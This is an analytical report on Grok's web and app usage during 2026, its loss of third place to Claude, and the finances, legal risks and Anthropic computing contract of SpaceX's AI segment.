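Visitors to grok.com opened an average of 21.4 pages per visit in February 2026 but 9.3 in October, according to Momentic. The average visit shortened much less, from 12 minutes 58 seconds to 10 minutes 3 seconds, so visitors spent about 36 seconds on each page in February and 65 in October. ChatGPT's visitors spent about 82 seconds on each page in October.

Opening many pages in quick succession fits making and browsing images better than reading long answers, and xAI ended free image generation between the two dates. But a website redesign could also change the number of pages Similarweb counts. Momentic attributes Grok's unusual figures to the site's mix of activities and its ties to X. Even if images are the reason, page counts can't show whether they were sexual.

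#### The claim of 6 billion images

At a staff meeting on February 11, an xAI executive said the company had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days. According to Reuters, he compared this with the 1 billion that Google had reported for its Nano Banana image tool over 30 days.

The claim implies an average of 200 million images a day. At the height of the scandal, Grok's account on X posted about half a million a day, or 0.25% of that. The 30 days covered by the claim also began after X started charging for images from the account. If the claim is accurate, nearly all of the images came from somewhere other than the public posts that caused the outrage.

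The total doesn't show how many people made the images. Six billion images would average about 51 for each of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features in March, but a small group of heavy users could have made most of them. The total also can't show growth, because the executive didn't give an earlier one for comparison. He didn't say how many of the images were sexual, either. If only 1% were, that would be 60 million, twenty times CCDH's estimate for Grok's account during the scandal.

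#### The end of free images

xAI stopped offering free image and video generation around March 19. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reported that brand-new accounts met a demand to subscribe before they could make a single image, and that paying users complained of sharply reduced limits. An xAI employee confirmed that the tool would be for subscribers only "in the near term", according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*.

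This is the closest thing to an experiment on the free tools. Web visits peaked at 326 million in March. According to Momentic, October's 203.8 million visits were 27% below April's, which puts April at about 279 million. That is 14% below March, or a little under 12% per day, since April is a day shorter. Free images may therefore have accounted for roughly a tenth of visits, although other things could also have changed in April.

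App downloads fell much further, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today linked the fall to X's restrictions, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on estimates by the research firm AppMagic. But without figures for February and March, it is unclear how much of the decline came before free images ended. Fading publicity would also have reduced downloads. The end of free access affected ordinary images as well as sexual ones.

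### Promotion inside X

Elliott's explanation is plausible because X shows a Grok button in the navigation bar to all of its hundreds of millions of users. The X subscriptions that include Grok can't have brought in many users, since most people use Grok for free.

The timing is less convincing evidence that promotion on X caused the growth. Grok became free for all X users on December 12, 2024, according to Panto, so X was promoting it throughout 2025. Yet visits to grok.com fell by 22% between March and June of that year. Steady promotion can help explain Grok's popularity, but not why growth resumed in October.

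X's support for the app's American launch had only moderate success. Musk and others promoted the app heavily on X, which also sent a notification to at least some of its users. Appfigures compared first-week downloads for five chatbot apps, and Grok came fourth, just ahead of Claude. Grok was the only one of the five that had not used paid advertising.

Apptopia tested Elliott's idea more directly by measuring how many Americans used both apps. Over three quarters ending in early 2026, the share of X users who also used Grok rose from 2% to 5%. The share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63% to 46%, because most of Grok's new users didn't use X.

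The next table shows what this means for every 100 people who used Grok at the start, assuming X's number of users did not change.

| | At the start | Three quarters later | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok users who also use X | 63 | 157 | 94 |
| Grok users who do not use X | 37 | 185 | 148 |
| All Grok users | 100 | 342 | 242 |

About 39% of the added users were on X. Apptopia rounded the 2% and 5%, so the true figure could be between about 34% and 42%. Not all of these X users came to Grok because of X, and some of the other added users may have seen Grok on X's website, which app data don't cover. Still, most of the added users did not have the habit Elliott's explanation depends on.

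Apptopia went too far when it concluded that Grok does not depend on X "in any way". It noted that less than 1% of sessions in the X app lead immediately to a session in the Grok app. But the same group of people made up 46% of Grok's American app users and 5% of X's, so X's app had about nine times as many American users. If users of each app opened it equally often, 1% of X's sessions would equal about 9% of Grok's. The share of X sessions that led to Grok had also doubled since December, and it excludes anyone who saw Grok on X and opened the Grok app the next day.

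The scandal also promoted Grok inside X, because Grok's account posted the pictures where other users could see them. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product said on January 6 that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Elliott's explanation and the one based on the scandal therefore overlap, and both probably apply to some of the same people.

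### Model releases, companions and the male audience

In Similarweb's data, Grok's web traffic jumped the most after xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. The website was also new to most people then, so the model can't be the only cause of the jump. Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025), published four days after the release, praised Grok's speed and predicted that it would become a serious competitor to ChatGPT.

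Visits rose by 27% in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, then fell for two months. Both releases produced a jump followed by stagnation or decline. The growth from October to January looks different, with four monthly increases of about 15% and no obvious jump. Similarweb's review of the year explains the spring surge but not the autumn one.

The effect of Grok 4's release on growth is hard to separate from that of Ani, a flirtatious anime chatbot character. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* reports that xAI added a companion of this kind about a week after the model. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained Ani's instructions, which told the chatbot to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Former employees told them that Musk was promoting a new measure, "user active seconds", which records how long people talk to Grok.

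Companions are more likely to explain how long people stayed than how many came. The most active tenth of American app users spent about 58 minutes a day in Grok in the spring of 2025 and nearly two hours in early 2026, according to Apptopia. Churn fell from 45% to 36% over the same period. If fewer people leave, the number of daily users can grow even when downloads don't, which may account for some of the steady growth in the autumn. Apptopia doesn't say what the heavy users were doing, and they could have been making videos rather than talking to Ani.

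The app's audience is another ambiguous clue. Men made up 82% of Grok's weekly American users over the six months to February, compared with 49.9% for ChatGPT and 45% for Gemini, according to Kantrowitz. AI use in general is much more balanced. In Epoch AI's poll, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used AI in the past week.

Kantrowitz connected the male audience with Grok's sexual features. But Claude's audience was 77.8% male, so an app can attract mostly men for other reasons. Apptopia also wrote that the proportion of men among Grok's users had been falling. If the people who came for sexual images in January were mostly men, that proportion would probably have risen, unless other features were attracting women at the same time.

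### Data that could settle the question

xAI could answer most of these questions from its own records. A daily count of new accounts in each country would show whether sign-ups followed local news coverage. The page or app from which people arrived would show how many came through X, and their first requests would show how many wanted a picture, a video or a conversation. xAI could also check how many of the people who joined in early January were still using Grok a month later, compared with those who joined in November.

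X could measure the effect of promotion by hiding the Grok button from a random group of users and comparing their sign-up rate with everyone else's. To measure the effect of sexual images, xAI would need to know what share of requests were for them and how often the people who made those requests came back after a refusal.

SpaceX has published none of this, though the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon could bring some of it out.

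## Checking whether third place lasted

Grok held third place in web visits only through February, and among American phone apps only until about April. Claude passed it on both measures. By July Grok was fifth on both, because DeepSeek had overtaken it again on the web and Apptopia had added Meta AI to its list of apps. Grok also had at least a third fewer daily American app users in June than in February.

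### Web visits from February to October

In February Grok had 298.5 million visits and Claude had 290.3 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026). Grok's 2.8% lead is about half its January lead over DeepSeek, which was already too small to establish which ranked higher. The article also gives DeepSeek 246.4 million visits and a 3.2% share, which are inconsistent. If Grok's visits were 3.4% of the total, DeepSeek's would be 2.8%. DeepSeek was behind Grok on either figure.

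The next table tracks Grok and the two rivals that passed it. Momentic publishes some of these totals. The others are calculated from its growth rates, so they may be off by a few million.

| 2026 | Grok | Grok, per day | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 314 million | 10.1 million | 298 million | 203 million |
| February | 299 million | 10.7 million | 246 million | 290 million |
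| March | 326 million | 10.5 million | – | 614 million |
| April | 279 million | 9.3 million | 410 million | 824 million |
| May | 245 million | 7.9 million | 431 million | 949 million |
| July | 210 million | 6.8 million | 345 million | 969 million |
| September | 206 million | 6.9 million | 358 million | 1,010 million |
| October | 204 million | 6.6 million | 373 million | 1,250 million |

Grok's total fell in February only because the month is short. Its visits per day rose by about 5%.

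Grok then lost third place to Claude in March. Its visits rose to a record 326 million, but Claude's more than doubled to 614 million. Similarweb would have to be overcounting Claude by almost 90% relative to Grok for that order to be wrong.

In Similarweb's own tracker, Grok was still ahead of DeepSeek in March, by 3.7% to 3.4% (PPC Land, 2026). By April DeepSeek was well ahead, and Grok was fifth. PPC Land also wrote that Claude's share jumped from 6.0% to 8.9% in a single month, but its timeline dates the 6.0% to March and the 8.9% to May. Momentic's April figure of 8.2% supports a rise over two months.

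DeepSeek's recovery came almost entirely from China, where its visits rose from about 100 million in January to about 160 million in September, or 44.5% of its September total. Outside China, DeepSeek had just under 200 million visits in both months, and Grok had slightly more than that in September. A ranking that excluded China would therefore put the two about level. With China included, DeepSeek led by more than 80% in October, which is hard to explain by measurement error.

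Grok would have been fifth in October even if it had kept its March record, since DeepSeek had 373 million visits, so its rank is a poor measure of its decline. Grok's visits were 37% below March and almost the same as in October 2025, which means it had lost all the growth of the autumn and winter. A year-on-year comparison therefore shows almost no change, despite the rise and fall in between.

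Grok's share of web visits fell from 3.5% in January to 1.9% in October. Total visits to the seven chatbots grew by about 20% over that period, so Grok's share would have fallen to 2.9% even if it had kept its January total of 314 million visits. Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.6 points Grok lost, and the drop in its own visits accounts for the other point.

The decline had nearly stopped by July. Grok's visits fell about 3% between July and October, but they were 1.8% higher in the week of October 19 than two weeks earlier. Momentic published these figures on November 5 and planned to report November's total in December.

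Grok did better in the United States, where it ranked fourth in October with a 2.6% share (51.5 million visits), compared with 1.0% for DeepSeek. Grok's American visits were up 11% from a year earlier. Its worldwide total had not changed, so visits from other countries must have fallen by 3% or 4%.

### Daily users of the American apps

Apptopia's briefs carry the app series to August. A dash in the table means that the text of the briefs gives no figure.

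| 2026 | Grok | Claude | Meta AI | Apps compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15.2% | 1.5% | – | Seven |
| February | 15.3% | Nearly 4% | – | Seven |
| March | 13.5% | 10% | – | Seven |
| April | – | 13.1% | – | Seven |
| May | 10.6% | – | – | Meta AI added |
| June | 8.7% | – | 15% | Meta AI added |
| July | – | 16.6% | 18% | Meta AI added |
| August | – | 14.4% | 17.7% | Unclear |

Grok's decline began in March, when its share slipped and its downloads fell by 13%. Blacker wrote at the time that this "may be the first sign of a plateau." Grok was still third that month, with Claude and Copilot at about 10% each. In April, Claude reached 13.1% while Grok gained no users, which put the two about level, and by June Claude was far ahead.

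Apptopia reported that daily use of Grok's app fell by 28.2% between April and June. Most of that loss came in June, when Grok's share fell by almost a fifth, from 10.6% to 8.7% of a total that includes Meta AI. The whole market also shrank that month, so Grok must have lost at least 18% of its daily users in June, compared with 1.7% for ChatGPT.

### How much of the fall came from adding Meta AI

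The figures for May and June come from a chart that already includes Meta AI, while those up to April don't. With Meta AI at 15% in June, the other seven apps had 85% of the total. Grok's share of those seven was

$$\frac{8.7}{100 - 15} \approx 10.2\%$$

Grok's published share fell from 15.3% in February to 8.7% in June, a drop of 6.6 points. If the list of chatbots had not changed, the share would have fallen by 5.1 points, to 10.2%. Adding Meta AI to the list accounts for the other 1.5 points, a little under a quarter of the apparent fall.

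Nearly all of that 5.1-point fall came from lost users. In March Grok's share fell from 15.3% to 13.5% while the market grew by 5%, so its daily users fell by about 7%. They did not rise in April, and then they fell by 28.2%. Multiplying the changes gives

$$\frac{13.5}{15.3} \times 1.05 \times (1 - 0.282) \approx 0.665$$

Grok's user count in June was therefore at most 66.5% of its February count. If the seven apps' combined total had stayed the same, a drop to 66.5% would have cut Grok's share from 15.3% to 10.2%, the figure on the old list. Claude grew enormously in those months, but ChatGPT and Copilot shrank, and the total barely changed.

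Grok's share fell by 5.0 points between January and June. The drop looks like 9.1 points, or about half of Grok's share, if the 17.8% that Reuters reported for January is compared directly with Apptopia's 8.7% for June. But 2.6 of those points come from the smaller apps that the Reuters version left out, and 1.5 come from Meta AI.

Adding Meta AI also cost Grok a place. On the old list it would have been fourth in July, behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

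### The small recovery in August

xAI released Grok 4.6, a new version of its model, on August 12. American downloads rose by 16.6% that month to 1.9 million, their first increase since January, and daily users rose by 1.9%, according to Apptopia. However, the average time each user spent in the app fell by 13.5%, while it rose by 6.8% across the other chatbots. Together the two changes mean that total time in Grok's app fell by about 12%.

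If the only newcomers were the extra 1.9%, they would not explain this even if they all closed the app as soon as they opened it. Either existing users spent less time in Grok, or lighter users replaced many of them. The most active tenth of users had been spending less time in the app for three months running, which suggests the first explanation is at least partly right.

The August shares in the table may also be based on a different set of apps, so they aren't safe to compare with earlier ones. Claude had 16.6% in July. In August it lost 7.0% of its daily users while the total for the top eight apps fell by 3.9%, so its share should have been about 16.1%, but Apptopia gives 14.4%. Meta AI gained users in the same month, yet its share fell from 18% to 17.7%. An August total that covered apps with roughly a tenth more users would explain both discrepancies. Microsoft merged its consumer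 Copilot app into its business app that month, and Apptopia may have started counting the merged app, though this is not in the brief.

### Other counts from the same months

Sensor Tower counts unique users across apps and websites, so it avoids the split between the two series. Digital Today (2026) reported Sensor Tower's worldwide shares for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, with Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each below 5%. Claude's share corresponded to 245 million monthly users, which means Grok had fewer than about 119 million, less than half as many as Claude. The published figures don't show how Grok ranked among the four smaller assistants.

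Moore, too, called Claude "the clear #3" in October. Her ranking uses August data from Similarweb and Sensor Tower, so it adds little independent evidence.

ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions with six chatbots in September, and no rival reached 10%, according to Graphite estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Graphite used Similarweb data to estimate that people had 76 billion sessions with the six, on the web and in apps. Grok was one of them, but the article gives no figure for it.

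### What drew people to Claude and Meta AI

Claude's biggest jump coincided with a political dispute. OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon), while Claude's maker, Anthropic, declined a partnership. According to *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's summary of its report (Huang, 2026), American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about 200% above their average in the week of March 9, and many of the people who left appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5.

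Blacker gave the dispute less weight. He noted that Claude's app had been climbing since late January, which he credited to product improvements and advertising. The February figures support him on the timing. Claude's app share more than doubled that month and its web visits rose by 43%, mostly before the dispute became front-page news. But the largest increases came in March, when web visits rose by 111% and daily app users by 167%, so the dispute probably brought in many people too.

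Unlike Grok's January burst of downloads, Claude's March growth lasted. Its web visits rose by another third in April and stayed above 940 million a month from May onward. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Similarweb data showing that the share of new users of Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45%. Publicity is a better explanation for why people tried Claude in March than for why they stayed.

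The 0.46% in Rijo's title can be reconciled with Blacker's point about advertising, though the two seem to conflict. Web traffic data don't record the source of an app download, and they count a visit as unpaid when somebody sees an advertisement and later types Claude's address. Huang reported that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on American advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier.

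Claude's visits rose another 24% in October, after Anthropic released three new models between September 22 and October 7. Momentic notes the timing but says its data can't tie the visits to any of the models.

The reasons for Meta AI's growth are much less clear, and Apptopia's briefs don't explain it, though they show that the app's audience was not very attached to it. Apptopia reported that Meta AI had about 2 million American daily users in July, who spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 minutes for ChatGPT's users. In August, Meta AI's churn was 53.0%. Grok had about half as many daily users by then, so its users would have needed to average about 19 minutes a day to match Meta AI's total time, less than the almost 22 minutes they had averaged in February.

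Meta's audience may have split since then. *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reported that in September Meta's separate Muse app, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, passed ChatGPT to become the top free iPhone app in the United States. If people move to Muse and Apptopia's list doesn't include it, the list will understate Meta's position.

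### Who stopped using Grok

Grok's daily users fell in number while high-frequency users made up a growing share of the total, reaching 57% by July. Apptopia inferred from this that casual users were leaving.

The pattern is common across chatbots. Blacker reported in May that about half of occasional users of AI apps stop in any given month, while almost no high-frequency users quit outright. People who downloaded Grok out of curiosity in January probably left in the same way. If half of them left every month, only one in eight remained by April, too few to account for the much larger loss in June.

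Casual users also add little to a daily count. As an invented example, suppose high-frequency users open Grok on 25 days a month and everyone else on five. For every 100 users in June, the 57 high-frequency users would add 47.5 to the average daily count and the other 43 would add about seven. If only casual users had left since April, about 129 of them would have had to leave for the daily count to fall by 28.2%. The share of high-frequency users would then have risen from 25% in April to 57% in June. Apptopia doesn't give the April percentage, but so large a change in two months is hard to believe, so some regular users probably left or cut back as well.

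It is unclear whether the users who left Grok went to Claude or ChatGPT. Apptopia found that a growing proportion of Grok's users also used those two apps, and that people spent more time in Grok in the 30 days after downloading one of them than in the 30 days before. ChatGPT was the only app that lost time in such a comparison, with its users spending 13.5% less time in it after downloading Claude. However, Apptopia measured average time per daily active user, which excludes people who have abandoned Grok. That average could therefore rise even if many of the people who tried Claude never came back to Grok.

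## What the added users were worth to xAI

Grok's users brought in little money compared with what SpaceX spent on AI. At the end of March 2026, about 1.9 million people paid for Grok's own plans. X and Grok subscriptions together earned less than $475 million in the first quarter, while the SpaceX division that includes Grok had an operating loss of $2.5 billion. That division's revenue rose sharply later in the year, mainly because it rented computers to other AI companies.

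Most of these figures come from SpaceX's prospectus, which became public on May 20, 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX amended it on June 3. The company reports Grok, X and its AI data centers as a single "AI segment", so the segment's losses include more than the chatbot's.

### How many users paid

SpaceX counted 6.3 million paying subscribers at the end of March, up from 4.9 million three months earlier. Most subscribed to X, but Grok's own plans accounted for most of the growth.

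| | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to X's plans | 4.1 million | 4.4 million | +0.3 million |
| Subscribers to Grok's own plans | 0.9 million | 1.9 million | +1.0 million |
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features | 89 million | 117 million | +28 million |

Dividing Grok's subscribers by its users gives a simple conversion rate for March:

$$\frac{1.9 \text{ million}}{117 \text{ million}} \approx 1.6\%$$

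The rate was about 1.0% in December. The 117 million users include people who use Grok only inside X, but the 1.9 million paying users exclude those who get it through a paid X plan. If all 4.4 million X subscribers used Grok and counted as paying for it, the rate would be 5.4%. So between about 1.6% and 5.4% of Grok users pay for better access.

Comparisons with rivals need the same care. OpenAI, for instance, reports ChatGPT's weekly users, and the same number of subscribers is a larger share of weekly users than of monthly users.

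Grok gained 1.0 million subscribers and 28 million users in three months, or one new subscriber for every 28 new users. That rate looks much better than before, but many of the new subscribers may have been long-time users. Free image generation ended less than two weeks before the count, which gave existing users a reason to pay. The March figure also includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic plan missing from the December figure. Some people may have subscribed for a month to keep making pictures and then canceled.

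### What the subscriptions earned

SpaceX's revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025, as Social Media Today reported. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) mistakenly gives that figure as the total for the year.

The segment's other figures confirm that the $365 million is an increase in revenue, not a total. The segment's revenue rose by $581 million in 2025, from $2,620 million to $3,201 million. SpaceX attributes $116 million of the rise to advertising and $465 million to "AI solutions and infrastructure", a category that covers subscriptions, data licensing and developers' use of Grok's models. The $365 million is part of that $465 million.

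According to the accounts for the first quarter of 2026, AI solutions and infrastructure earned $475 million, and subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier. Subscriptions must therefore have earned at least $177 million and less than $475 million. xAI had about 5.6 million subscribers on average over the quarter, so the average subscriber paid between $11 and $28 a month.

About a quarter of those subscribers were on Grok's own plans. If they paid the same on average as X's subscribers, Grok's plans earned less than $120 million in the quarter, though the figure could be higher if Grok's plans cost more on average. Even if Grok's users had generated the entire $475 million, including the data licensing, that would be only about $1.50 a month per user.

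Subscription revenue was growing quickly, however. The year-on-year increase of $177 million was almost twice the average quarterly increase of about $91 million in 2025. Some of this growth came from X's plans, but SpaceX doesn't disclose how much.

Advertising revenue fell by $100 million from a year earlier, to $343 million, which canceled more than half of the gain and left the segment's total revenue up only 12.5%. SpaceX says that rebuilding X's advertising system briefly disrupted sales. But the quarter also included the worst weeks of the image scandal, which may have kept some advertisers away. If the scandal caused even a third of that drop, the loss would offset a substantial part of what Grok's new subscribers paid.

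### What the AI segment spent

The segment's costs were far higher than its revenue, mainly because of research and development.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,201 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 2,178 | 456 |
| Research and development | 5,064 | 2,379 |
| Other operating costs | 2,314 | 452 |
| Operating loss | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Capital spending | 12,727 | 7,723 |

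The operating loss in 2025 exceeded the $4.4 billion operating profit of the segment that runs Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In the first three months of 2026, capital spending on long-lasting assets such as data centers and processors reached 61% of the 2025 total.

Adding capital spending to the operating loss would count some of the spending twice, because the loss already includes depreciation, which spreads the cost of a processor over several years. The title *xAI burned $6.4B last year* is misleading because $6.4 billion is an operating loss, not the amount of cash spent. Without depreciation and some other items, the segment lost about $1.2 billion in 2025. Adding the $12.7 billion in capital spending to that smaller loss gives roughly $14 billion, a better estimate of the cash it used.

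Little of this was the cost of serving Grok's new users. Research and development is mainly model training, which costs the same however many people use the model. The 2025 loss also includes $487 million in restructuring charges that go back to Musk's purchase of Twitter. The first-quarter loss works out to $21 for each of 117 million users, but SpaceX would not have saved that much for every user who left.

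The best indication of what users cost is in the cost of revenue. Infrastructure and cloud computing costs in that category rose by $412 million in 2025, an increase SpaceX called "attributable to increased subscriber revenue." Subscription revenue rose by $365 million. On these figures, the added subscriptions did not cover the added computing, although some of that computing probably served people who used Grok for free.

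The first quarter of 2026 looks much better. Subscription revenue rose $177 million from a year earlier, while the cost of revenue rose only $5 million. This was partly because an $89 million fall in write-downs of older technology offset increases in payment-processing fees and in payments to people who post on X. SpaceX reported no comparable jump in the cost of serving users.

That doesn't prove the new users were cheap to serve. Depreciation of processors recorded under research and development rose by $908 million in the same quarter. A company can use the same processors to train models and to answer users' questions, so the apparent cost of its users depends on how it divides the processors' cost between the two.

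### Legal and reputational risk

SpaceX warned investors that two Grok features "present heightened risks": "Spicy" Imagine Mode, for pictures and videos, and "Unhinged" Voice Mode, for conversation. The risks included nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, lawsuits, and a backlash from users or advertisers. SpaceX also warned that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores for breaking content rules, and said it had already lost access to some markets.

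The warning shows that SpaceX was still offering these features in June, five months after the scandal, and knew they could cost it money. It is not a forecast, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong in this part of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits.

The plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits over Grok's images want to pursue them as class actions. They are asking for compensation, punitive damages and any profits xAI made from the images. SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously.

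At the end of March, SpaceX had set aside $399 million for lawsuits across the whole company. It doesn't disclose how much of that, if any, is for cases over Grok's images. Two older cases could account for most of it. A court ordered Twitter to pay $172 million, including interest, for infringing a video-sharing patent, and the European Commission fined X roughly $140 million. X is challenging both. If SpaceX had set aside the full amount for each, less than $90 million would remain for everything else.

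SpaceX may have set aside nothing for the image cases. A company records a provision only when it considers a loss probable and can estimate it, and SpaceX said it could not estimate possible losses in its other cases. Having no provision would therefore not mean that SpaceX expects to pay nothing.

The March figure also predates the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon. Virginia is seeking $2,500 per willful violation. At that rate, 100,000 violations, a number chosen only for illustration, would cost $250 million, at least twice what Grok's own plans earned in the first quarter if their subscribers paid the same as X's. The AI segment's legal expenses were already $33 million higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, though not all of the increase was related to Grok.

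### The computing contract with Anthropic

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude had overtaken Grok in web visits two months earlier. SpaceX provides about 325,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus and Colossus II, its data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. After a reduced fee in May and June 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data.

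Anthropic's payments are far more than Grok earns from consumers. At the full rate, Anthropic pays about $41 million a day, so twelve days of payments bring in more than SpaceX earned in the first quarter from X and Grok subscriptions, data licensing and developers combined. SpaceX had 6.3 million subscribers, and would need about 44 million to bring in $1.25 billion a month from subscriptions, even at the highest possible average price of $28 a month.

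The payments from July 2026 to May 2029 would total almost $44 billion, but after the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At any given time, SpaceX can therefore count on only about three more months of payments, or $3.75 billion. The payments are also revenue rather than profit, since SpaceX has to pay for the processors, buildings and electricity.

Some of the $20 billion that SpaceX spent on AI between January 2025 and March 2026 paid for computers it now rents out under the contract, so not all of that sum was the cost of building Grok's audience. It is unclear whether the rental is a bad sign for Grok. SpaceX may have rented out processors because fewer people used Grok than it had planned for, or because renting was the most profitable use for them. It says it still has enough capacity for its own models, and it was training Grok 5 at Colossus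 II.

Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that revenue from the AI segment, by then renamed "Super Intelligence", rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. Three months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate would equal about half of the third-quarter figure. The segment also rents computers to Google, and Gerut lists SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, as another reason for the increase.

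The AI segment was probably profitable by then. SpaceX had an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, and Starlink earned $2.37 billion of it, so the rocket and AI segments together must have earned the other $0.42 billion. The rocket segment lost money in 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026. If it lost money again in the third quarter, the AI segment made more than $0.42 billion, compared with a loss of almost $2.5 billion two quarters earlier. SpaceX was still investing heavily, with company-wide capital spending of $19.6 billion that quarter.

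### Whether the gain in share bodes well for xAI

A larger share of chatbot users could benefit xAI. Some of the new users might subscribe, others would see advertisements on X, and a popular product might attract business customers. The strongest evidence for this view is that Grok's subscribers more than doubled, from 0.9 to 1.9 million, in a quarter when the number of users rose by 31%.

To cover the AI segment's first-quarter loss with subscriptions alone, SpaceX would have needed about 29 million more subscribers at $28 a month, even if serving them had cost nothing. That is a quarter of everyone who used Grok in March. A few more points of market share would have done little to cover the loss unless a much larger proportion of users had started paying.

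Many of the added users also left within months. Subscribers may have been more likely to stay than free users, so revenue may have fallen less than usage. An autumn subscriber count would be a much better measure of what the winter's growth was worth than Grok's share of daily users in January.

The segment's revenue rose about ninefold between the first and third quarters, while Grok's audience shrank. Even if X and Grok had doubled their combined first-quarter revenue of $818 million, they would have brought in only about 22% of the segment's third-quarter total. An investor could therefore have correctly predicted the fall in Grok's market share and still badly misjudged the segment's revenue.

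In its pitch to investors, SpaceX estimated the potential market for AI at $26.5 trillion. Consumer subscriptions made up $760 billion of that, or less than 3%, and business applications $22.7 trillion. Such estimates are speculative, and companies selling shares have a reason to make them large, but these show where SpaceX hoped to make its money. Its agreement with Cursor valued that company at $60 billion, and SpaceX said data from programmers at work would help it train Grok. It was willing to pay a great deal for access to these programmers, a different group from the people who downloaded Grok in January to make pictures.
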